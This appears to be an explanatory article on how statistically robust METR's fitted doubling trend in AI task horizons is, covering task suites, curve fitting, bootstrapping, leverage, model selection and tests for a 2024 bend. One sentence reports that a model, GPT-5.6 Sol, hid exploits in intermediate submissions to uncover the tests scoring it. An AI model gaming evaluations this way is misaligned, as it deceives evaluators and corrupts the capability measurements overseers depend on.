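# How Statistically Robust Is the Fitted Trend in AI Task Horizons?

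## What is a task horizon, and how is its trend fitted?

A task horizon, or time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. If an AI model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated horizons for 12 leading AI models, from OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, to its o3, released in April 2025. They plotted the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, and the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, here with a doubling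 time of about seven months.

Forecasters extend this line to estimate when AI systems could take on month-long or year-long projects. The reliability of such a forecast depends on how precisely the data determine the slope, which is estimated in several steps, starting with people and AI systems attempting the same tasks.

### Tasks, people and runs

The 2025 suite contains 170 tasks. HCAST supplies 97 of them, which cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from example files. RE-Bench supplies seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. In one of these, the solver receives a language model with a scrambled embedding table (the part that turns words into numbers) and must recover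 as much of the model's original performance as possible. The remaining 66 tasks, the "software atomic actions" or SWAA, take people seconds. In one, the solver picks which of four files most likely contains a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks because the oldest AI models cannot complete longer ones. GPT-3 scored zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench.

METR measures a task's length by timing people doing it. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. METR's own staff timed themselves on the SWAA tasks, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, three successes at 30, 60 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 minutes, against an ordinary average of 70. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human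 times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts AI performance better. On RE-Bench, everybody instead gets eight hours and the score varies. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

An AI model needs a scaffold to open files or run programs. This software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats the cycle until the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, using the same scaffold for most models. (GPT-2 could not work with any scaffold, so they gave it zeros on all tasks longer than those in SWAA.) They scored each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes, but for tasks with a graded score they set a threshold. On HCAST, the threshold was the score that the human participants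 had to reach, and on RE-Bench it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A run that falls just short of the threshold therefore counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

The passes and failures of one AI model, set against the lengths of the tasks, give a cloud of points that thins out as tasks get longer. Through it Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, separately for each AI model:

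p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI model completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The logarithms are natural. The fit estimates h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the success probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, whatever the value of β.

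Rearranging the formula in terms of odds makes it easier to use:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose an AI model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1. A 15-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are four to one, or 80%. At 60 minutes they are even. At 240 minutes they are one to four, or 20%. A different β leaves the middle value alone and changes the other two:

| β | 15-minute task | 60-minute task | 240-minute task | 80% time horizon |
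|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 3.75 minutes |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 30 minutes |

The last column follows from the same equation. At p = 0.8 the odds are four, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the steeper the curve, the smaller the gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1, close to the middle row of the table. They also found nearly the same doubling time for both (204 days for the 80% horizon, 207 for the 50% horizon). This agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would, because the same two parameters determine both horizons, as one of the paper's main authors explained in a note that METR published. Better results on very long tasks can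 even lower an AI model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve.

Logistic regression finds the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Because HCAST and SWAA tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, Kwa and colleagues give each task from a family of n the weight 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. They also add a small penalty, called regularisation, that keeps the parameters from running to extreme values. METR corrected a mistake in this penalty in March 2026, and the correction changed its published measurements.

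The formula comes from item response theory, the mathematics behind many standardised exams. An exam board estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the answers alone. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of human time, so the horizon comes out in minutes instead of on an abstract ability scale, and one AI model's horizon does not depend on which others METR tested. However, the fit treats the human times as exact, so any error in them carries over directly into the horizon.

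### What a horizon means

A "two-hour horizon" refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long the AI model can work alone. According to the Q&A on METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Long stretches of easy work also don't count as long tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

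The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore learns little from the average about whether the model will manage a particular job.

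The two hours are measured for people METR hires, who know their field but not the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the codebase would often need less time. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nearly all of them are software, machine-learning or cybersecurity work. Horizons for other kinds of work can be very different; the METR note puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. The note also warns against reading a horizon as a limit for safe delegation, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

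### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage each AI model becomes a single point, with its horizon on one axis and the date of its first public announcement on the other. Only frontier AI models enter the fit, those which had the highest measured horizon, or tied for it, when they came out. Through these points Kwa and colleagues draw an ordinary least-squares line:

log h = a + b × d

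where d is the release date in days, a sets the height of the line and b its slope. Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Because the distances are logarithmic, a horizon at twice the line's value counts as the same miss whether it is four seconds where the line has two, or four hours where the line has two. Every point also has the same weight, however uncertain its horizon. Kwa and colleagues tried weighting the points and found that it made little difference.

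The horizon doubles when log h grows by log 2. If that takes T days, then b × T = log 2, and

T = log 2 / b

A slope of 0.00335 per day gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.00335, or 207 days, which is growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. The first and last models in the series give a rough check. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and o3 one of about 110 minutes, roughly 3,300 times longer, or 11.7 doublings. Their release dates are about 2,250 days apart, so the horizon doubled roughly every 190 days. The fitted line is a little less steep because it also has to pass near the ten AI models in between, and o3 lies well above it.

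### How the bootstrap works

METR estimates the error range for this slope with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to imitate repeating the whole experiment. Kwa and colleagues first draw task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. They draw tasks from each family in the same way, then runs from each task. They then refit every AI model's curve and the trend line to the resampled data and record the doubling time. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the doubling times as the confidence interval.

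The three levels matter because tasks in the same family are similar. An AI model that can fill in a small crossword has a fair chance with a bigger one, so a bootstrap that resampled individual tasks independently would treat those two successes as unrelated evidence and produce too narrow a range.

The range for a single AI model is still wide. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR note says its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The slope is much better determined because the errors of different AI models are correlated. If a redraw contains easy tasks, it raises all the horizons together. Doubling every horizon adds log 2 to every point, which raises a and leaves the slope b unchanged.

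The interval reflects only the random sampling of tasks and runs. Each of the 10,000 repetitions uses the same AI models and human times, and assumes a logistic curve and a straight-line trend, so the interval doesn't measure how much the doubling time would change if any of these were different.

### The headline figure and the tracker since

In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. That interval corresponds to the horizon growing by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 per year. The exponential curve accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, with the exact figure depending on the data and method.

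METR has kept adding AI models since then. In January 2026 it replaced the original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days on both suites, but it was much shorter on both for recent years alone. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 changed to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. METR now makes six runs per task.

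Since then, the longest horizons have been difficult to measure, because a horizon is only measurable if the suite has enough tasks that the AI model fails. METR (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its February progress report. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That was still the latest entry at the start of September, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent AI models without a horizon.

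In June, METR (2026) did start to run a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on TH1.1, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that would score it. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

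On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest evaluations of public AI models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on it. Because the new plot and TH1.1 use different mixtures of tasks, part of any difference between their horizons may be due to the tasks.

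A doubling time such as 207 days thus depends on which AI models METR counts as frontier, which tasks are in the suite, how long it estimates those tasks take humans, what curve it fits to the passes and failures, which scaffold and scoring rules it applies, and which dates and trend shape it uses in the final fit. These choices may not matter equally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied only the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons of individual models changed considerably more.

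## How many AI models determine the slope?

Kwa and colleagues tested 16 AI models for their 2025 paper but fitted the trend line to only 12. Three of the 12 came out before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), two in 2023 (both versions of GPT-4), and seven in 2024 and 2025.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is inconsistent about how many frontier models determine the slope. It gives 12 in most places and 11 in its closing summary. The 11 is probably left over from before the researchers added o3. The introduction to the first version gave 13.

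By January 2026, METR had TH1 horizons for 33 AI models, 17 of them frontier models. Going by its published horizons, the five models added to the trend line were Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-measured only 14 of the 33, including 11 frontier models. It left out the others because their developers had withdrawn them, they needed a substantially different scaffold, or they were too far behind the frontier at release to have much effect on the trend.

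| Trend line | Models before 2023 | Models from 2023 | Models from 2024 on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| TH1, January 2026 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| TH1.1 alone | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| TH1.1 plus three TH1 horizons | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

The evidence for faster growth since 2024 therefore comes from nine models on the new suite. The original evidence came from even fewer, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* called it speculative because it had "only 6 data points". METR publishes its since-2024 doubling time without a confidence interval.

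### The three oldest models

The last row of the table combines new measurements with older TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR reused because these models could not run on TH1.1 without major changes to the scaffold. These three points were already measured less directly than the others. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the nearest available models, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and plotted them at the release dates of the originals. OpenAI advertises the replacements as equivalent. If they are better than the originals, the early part of the line is too high and the true doubling time is shorter than the fitted one.

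GPT-2's scores of zero on the longer tasks are assumed, but Kwa and colleagues found that removing them had a negligible effect. GPT-3.5's horizon is harder to estimate. The model succeeded on 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon falls between the two sets, where the suite has few tasks.

Combining the two suites also assumes that horizons on TH1 and TH1.1 are interchangeable. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested this with seven AI models that have horizons on both. If the suites differed only by a constant factor, each doubling on TH1 would correspond to one doubling on TH1.1. Costa estimated 1.206 doublings on TH1.1, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, and leaving out each model in turn gave values from 1.126 to 1.275. TH1.1 seems to spread the models further apart. Extending this relationship down to GPT-2 would lower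 the early horizons and make the hybrid line steeper.

It probably doesn't extend that far, because METR added only HCAST tasks and GPT-2's horizon comes entirely from SWAA. The estimate is also imprecise. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to detect a departure of about 25% from a simple shift, but that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31.

### Leverage

The number of points matters less than where they lie. Leverage measures how strongly one point pulls a fitted line towards itself. For n models with release dates d₁ to dₙ and an average date d̄, the leverage of model i is

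ℓᵢ = 1/n + (dᵢ − d̄)²/S, where S = Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²

Leverage lies between 1/n and 1. If a model has a leverage of 0.9, raising its log horizon by some amount raises the fitted line at that model's date by 90% of that amount. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so a higher leverage for one point leaves less for the others. The formula uses only the dates, so the horizons don't affect leverage.

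Five of METR's January 2026 horizons illustrate the effect: GPT-4 (3.5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the other four came out within nine months of each other in 2025. A least-squares line through the five gives a doubling time of 151 days. METR's own fit includes more models.

| AI model | Leverage | Doubling time without it | Doubling time if its horizon were twice as long |
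|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 120 days | 181 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.20 | 150 days | 149 days |
| o3 | 0.22 | 152 days | 148 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 153 days | 144 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 153 days | 140 days |

Removing any of the 2025 models changes the doubling time by at most two days or so, while removing GPT-4 shortens it by 31. The five-point line nevertheless passes very close to GPT-4, at 3.3 minutes against the measured 3.5, so a plot of the fit would give no hint of a problem. The formula for deleting a point explains this:

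b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (dᵢ − d̄) × eᵢ / (S × (1 − ℓᵢ))

Here b is the slope with all the points, b₍₋ᵢ₎ is the slope without model i, and eᵢ is the distance between model i and the full line. GPT-4's distance is only 0.09 of a doubling, but 1 − ℓ is 0.06, and dividing by it multiplies the effect by about 17. The full line is close to GPT-4 because GPT-4's own point strongly affects the fit. A line fitted to the other four models and extended backwards would predict a horizon of 1.2 minutes for GPT-4.

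This doesn't make 120 days the better estimate. A distant point also makes the slope more precise, because the slope's standard error is the scatter around the line divided by √S. With GPT-4, the usual 95% interval for the example runs from 124 to 193 days. Without it, the four remaining models span only nine months, and the interval widens to about 66 to 690 days. Dropping GPT-4 makes sense if the pace of progress changed after 2023, because one straight line would then no longer describe the whole period. Otherwise, dropping it discards most of the information about the slope.

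METR's own trend line since 2023 is fitted to 11 models, and GPT-4's leverage falls to about 0.5, so changes to its horizon still affect the slope. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Based on the release dates, restoring only those two old values would lengthen the since-2023 doubling time from 131 days to roughly 150. The March version's new horizon comes from METR's old evaluation software, because OpenAI retired the model before METR finished moving to the new software.

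The three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have most of the influence on the long line. They account for about 70% of S in both the 2025 paper and the hybrid. This helps explain why METR got a doubling time of 196 days on both suites over the whole period, although the suites disagree on recent years. Because the two long lines share their three most influential points, their agreement is weak evidence about whether the new tasks changed the trend.

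An error in a single horizon still affects the long line less than it affects the five-point example, because the long line spans more than six years and about 12 doublings. If GPT-2's true horizon were four seconds instead of two, the doubling time would be about 220 days instead of 207. If davinci-002's horizon were twice that of the original GPT-3, correcting for the difference would give a doubling time of about 199 days.

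The newest models, at the other end of the line, have the least certain horizons. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 9. If this model is added to the five-point example, switching between the two values changes the doubling time only from 144 to 148 days. Without GPT-4 to steady the line, the same switch changes it from 109 to 121 days. Trends fitted over short, recent periods are therefore more sensitive to errors in horizons near the limit of what the task suite can measure.

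### What selecting record-setters does

A model qualifies for the trend line by its measured horizon, which includes measurement error, so a model whose horizon was overestimated is more likely to qualify than an equally good one whose horizon was underestimated. An overestimate also raises the threshold for the next model, which may then fail to qualify even though its true horizon is longer.

METR's TH1 horizons show how close the decisions about which models qualify can be. o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4 had 86 in May and did not qualify. Grok 4 (109, in July), Claude Opus 4.1 (114, in August) and GPT-5 (138, two days later) all did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had 122 and did not. The intervals around these estimates all overlap heavily, and a new set of runs could have produced a different list. The overlap makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because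 much of the error is common to all models and doesn't change their ranking.

Selecting only record-setting models certainly raises the level of the fitted line. It affects the slope only if the size of the bias changes over time, and there are reasons to think it does. GPT-3 was so far ahead of GPT-2 that luck played no part in its record, and the same holds for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2025, competing developers released models within weeks of each other, often with time horizons less than half a doubling apart, so luck had more influence on which models set records. The recent points are then inflated more than the old ones, which makes the fitted doubling time too short.

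The effect is probably modest. If luck had made the four 2025 horizons in the example 23% too long and had not affected GPT-4's, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 159 days. The slope of a line through the 2025 models alone would not change, because every point has the same bias.

METR also selects models before it tests them. Its tracker's history includes open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen models, so the forum post *How to game the METR plot* goes too far when it argues that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier. METR did, however, leave models that lagged the frontier out of TH1.1. Choosing models before measuring them can't favour lucky measurements, but it can leave gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, and explains that it prioritises evaluations that inform assessments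 of autonomy risks.

### Resampling the models and adding the others

The bootstrap behind METR's published interval keeps the list of AI models fixed. In a separate sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models 10,000 times and refitted the line, but they reported the effect on the projected date of a one-month horizon, not on the doubling time. With 12 models, a given model is missing from about 35% of such resamples, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both missing from about 11%. Resampling the models therefore tests how the fit changes when influential points are missing. It does not correct for the selection of record-setters unless the researchers also repeat the selection, because any subset of a list of records still shows rising horizons.

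The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* runs a cruder version of the same check, repeatedly deleting a random 20% of the record-setting models. A line with one bend usually still fitted better than a straight one. The estimated date of the bend was less stable, with the middle 90% of results running from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Here too the result depends heavily on a few early models, since deleting some of them leaves little data to define the slower part of the trend.

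Another check on the selection is to include the AI models that set no record. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits one statistical model to all the TH1.1 data, estimating task difficulty and AI model ability together. Its exponential version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The 4.3-month estimate is about 131 days, the same as METR's figure for record-setters since 2023.

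The agreement is reassuring but only a weak test of the selection effect. Only three of the 14 models METR first measured on TH1.1 were not frontier models, and METR had already excluded models far behind the frontier. The post's fit also includes GPT-5.2, which METR added later, and handles task difficulty differently, so the effects of two differences could have cancelled out.

Additional models are also not fully independent observations. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's TH1.1 programme. Costa notes that results with the same tasks, protocols and fitting choices can also share errors.

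### What the o3 test can show

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with p = 0.006. If o3 had followed the same trend as the earlier models, with the same scatter, a deviation this large would occur about six times in a thousand. They got the same result when they gave partial credit for incomplete solutions.

The small p-value makes ordinary scatter an unlikely explanation, but the calculation estimates that scatter from only about ten other models. If the researchers had checked all 12 models and reported the most extreme, scatter alone would have produced at least one p-value this low about 7% of the time. The newest model is a natural one to test, though, so correcting for all 12 is probably too strict.

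Even if o3's deviation from the trend is real, it could reflect faster growth, a one-time jump, or a task suite that suited o3 unusually well. On RE-Bench, o3 succeeded in 40% of runs, against 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while on HCAST it improved only from 58% to 65%. RE-Bench's seven research-engineering tasks may therefore account for much of its lead. o3's measured horizon also depends on the setup. The paper gives 110 minutes, and METR's later measurements range from 78 minutes, for the old tasks on the new evaluation software, to 121 minutes on TH1.1.

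Later models provide better evidence than the test. If o3's result had been luck, its successors should have fallen back towards the old line. Instead, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, a doubling every 137 days, and from 121 to 320 minutes on TH1.1, a doubling every 158 days. Both doubling times are shorter than the long-run trend's 207 days, although each is based on just two models and the horizon of Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. Kwa and colleagues judged seven models too few to tell whether the growth rate had changed in 2024, and left a formal test for a change of slope to future work.

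## How much does the slope depend on the period and the shape of the trend?

Because growth seems to have sped up after 2023, the doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts. METR published doubling times for three starting years in January 2026, on both of its task suites:

| AI models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for the three oldest models | 3.6-fold |
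| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, and all the figures predate METR's correction of March 2026. On both suites, each later start date gives a shorter doubling time. TH1.1 shows faster recent growth than TH1, which METR attributes mainly to a slightly different mix of tasks. The interval for the period since 2023 lies entirely below the long-run doubling time of 196 days on TH1.1 but includes it on TH1, so the difference on TH1 could be sampling error.

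Other published doubling times measure different things:

- The supplement to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a separate fit to METR's 80% horizons from February 2019 to November 2025. It gives 6.8 months (6.0 to 7.8), or about 207 days, close to the long-run figure for the 50% horizon.
- In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss's estimate of 4.3 months describes only AI models on TH1.1, the oldest from 2023.
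- In the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a response to TH1.1, the author puts current growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is a doubling every 110 days, which falls between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

The three periods in METR's table overlap, and every AI model since 2024 is in all of them, so the rows are not independent estimates. Their slopes differ because the horizon grew unevenly. It rose from about two seconds with GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling roughly every 220 days. Over the next 14 months it rose by only half a doubling, to about 5 minutes (the TH1.1 value for GPT-4o). It then doubled six times in 18 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5.

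A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore begins at the end of a slow period, and some of the fast growth it measures could be catching up to the earlier trend. That can't explain all of it, because the horizon went well past the earlier trend. A line that starts at GPT-2's two seconds and doubles every 207 days reaches about three hours in February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, or 9 hours under the alternative treatment of short tasks.

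### Reaching back to 2019

METR's first attempt at a trend used nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, measured only on HCAST and RE-Bench. In this exploratory work for the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months. The error range was very wide because only two of the models came from 2023 and the horizons covered just five doublings. With the 2024 models alone, the doubling time fell to about three months. The researchers concluded that extrapolating from these data would not be robust.

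To extend the trend further back, the researchers wrote the SWAA tasks, which cut the length of the shortest task from about a minute to under two seconds. They then checked whether the recent data alone gave the same trend as the full series by fitting a line to the models from 2023 to 2025, without the SWAA tasks, and extending it backwards (a retrodiction). The line had a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 for the full series, a difference they judged to be within the margin of error.

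If we extrapolate back four years from GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes, a 207-day doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 2 seconds, which is what METR measured. The 172-day doubling time from the 2023 to 2025 trend gives 0.8 seconds. That is too short by a factor of two or three, which is small next to the uncertainty of a single horizon. The three-month doubling time from 2024 alone gives 0.004 seconds, so that trend describes the earlier years very poorly.

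The retrodiction supports a roughly constant rate up to 2023 more than it supports a constant rate since. It can show whether the recent slope fits the old horizons, but a line through 2023 to 2025 averages over any change during those years. The 2024 estimate is also unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on the full suite, compared with about three months in the exploratory work.

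### Testing for a break in 2024

The original line explains at least 96% of the variation, but this close fit does not rule out a change of slope. If the growth rate had doubled halfway through an evenly spaced, noise-free series, a single straight line would still explain 97% of the variation. This is because the horizons span so many doublings that almost any steadily rising series looks straight.

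A direct test adds a bend to the line:

log h = a + b × d + c × max(0, d − k)

The last term is zero until the date k, so the slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. If c is zero, there is no bend. When a researcher chooses k before looking at the horizons, the test for a bend is simple. The researcher fits the line with and without the bend, measures how much the bend reduces the squared distances between line and points, and calculates how often random scatter around a straight line would produce a reduction at least that large. With the usual 5% threshold, a straight trend will look bent 5% of the time.

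Researchers picked early 2024 from the data, either by seeing the bend on METR's plot or by having software try many dates and keep the one that fitted best. Trying many dates makes it more likely that random scatter will look like a bend at one of them. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so the chance in a real search is lower, but it is still above 5%.

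A sound test would simulate many series of horizons from a straight line with realistic scatter, search each series for its best bend, and count how often the bend improves the fit as much as it does in the real series. This is a form of change-point analysis, which Kwa and colleagues left to future work.

The forum analyses use information criteria instead. These scores reward a close fit and penalise each extra parameter, and lower is better. Two common ones are

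BIC = n × log(S/n) + m × log n

AIC = n × log(S/n) + 2m

where n is the number of AI models, m the number of parameters and S the sum of squared distances from the line. With 17 models, a bend must reduce S by at least 28% to improve the BIC if both c and k count as parameters. If the software treats k as given, because an earlier step has already found it, a reduction of 15% is enough. The corresponding thresholds for AIC are 21% and 11%. Even the stricter count is lenient. If the trend is really straight, no true value of k exists, and the search can place the bend wherever the scatter happens to suit it.

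*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a lower BIC for a line with a bend around February or March 2024 than for a straight line. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* compares a straight line, a quadratic and a bent line by AIC. The bent line scored best, with the bend in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. These results aren't separate confirmations, since both analyses use nearly the same METR data and the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same success curve.

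The estimated date is less certain than these results suggest. Half of the estimates from the first author's random deletions fell between late February and early May 2024, but some lay more than a year earlier. The estimates stop abruptly in mid-May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. No model set a record on METR's original suite between November 2023 and GPT-4o, so the horizons can't show when in those six months a change took place, and the estimated date is just where the two fitted lines cross.

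The horizons in this period, about 4 to 9 minutes on the original suite, also lie just above a range with few tasks, because SWAA mostly covers tasks of 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST mostly covers tasks longer than 4 minutes (Kwa et al.). An error in the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions would change both the size and the date of the bend.

### Does the bend predict later models?

A better safeguard against overfitting is to test a curve on models that weren't used to fit it. The research institute Epoch AI did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) for four measures of AI capability, including METR's TH1.1 horizon. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It then predicted the later results, added one more observation and repeated the process. It had chosen the average error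 over the following six months as its main measure of accuracy.

On three of the measures, including the METR horizon, curves with accelerating growth predicted better than a straight line. The best overall fit came from two lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for all others. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted, for example by using all the main numbered releases instead of only record-setters.

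For any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It also describes its method of ranking the curves as approximate, not a formal statistical test. Cross-validation of this kind penalises a curve for fitting noise, but it can't correct for how the candidate curves were chosen. By 2026, it was already known that reasoning models had done well, which gave an advantage to a curve with a separate line for them.

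The split between reasoning models and other models also conflicts slightly with a bend in early 2024, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several earlier models already lay on the faster trend. One commenter suggested that developers were using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that reasoned at length, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, as a possible example. Epoch AI likewise says that several related changes arrived within a few months. There are too few models from 2024 to tell these explanations apart, but they lead to different forecasts, because a one-time jump raises the line by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper trend moves it further above the old one over time.

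### Four shapes that fit almost equally well

Growth may also have accelerated gradually, without a bend. Moss's February 2026 reanalysis compared four smooth trends on TH1.1, using data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It replaced METR's two stages with a single fit based on Bayesian item response theory. Bayesian estimation starts from prior assumptions about the parameters and updates them with the data.

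In Moss's statistical model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random deviation, because tasks of the same length can be much easier or harder for AI. This deviation is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Each AI model's ability is

ability = f(release date) + deviation

where f is the trend and the deviation allows models released at the same time to differ. Moss tried four versions of f:

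| Shape of f | Parameters | What it means for the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential growth with a constant doubling time |
| Quadratic | 3 | The doubling time keeps getting shorter |
| Power law | 3 | The doubling time can get shorter or longer, depending on an estimated exponent |
| Saturating | 4 | Growth levels off at a ceiling |

Moss scored each version on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the fit gave to the actual outcomes, and the four versions differed by at most about six points. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, were all near 0.067, whereas a forecast of 50% for everything would score 0.25. The four shapes therefore describe the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ. On average, the linear shape reaches a one-month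 horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the saturating shape almost never reaches one.

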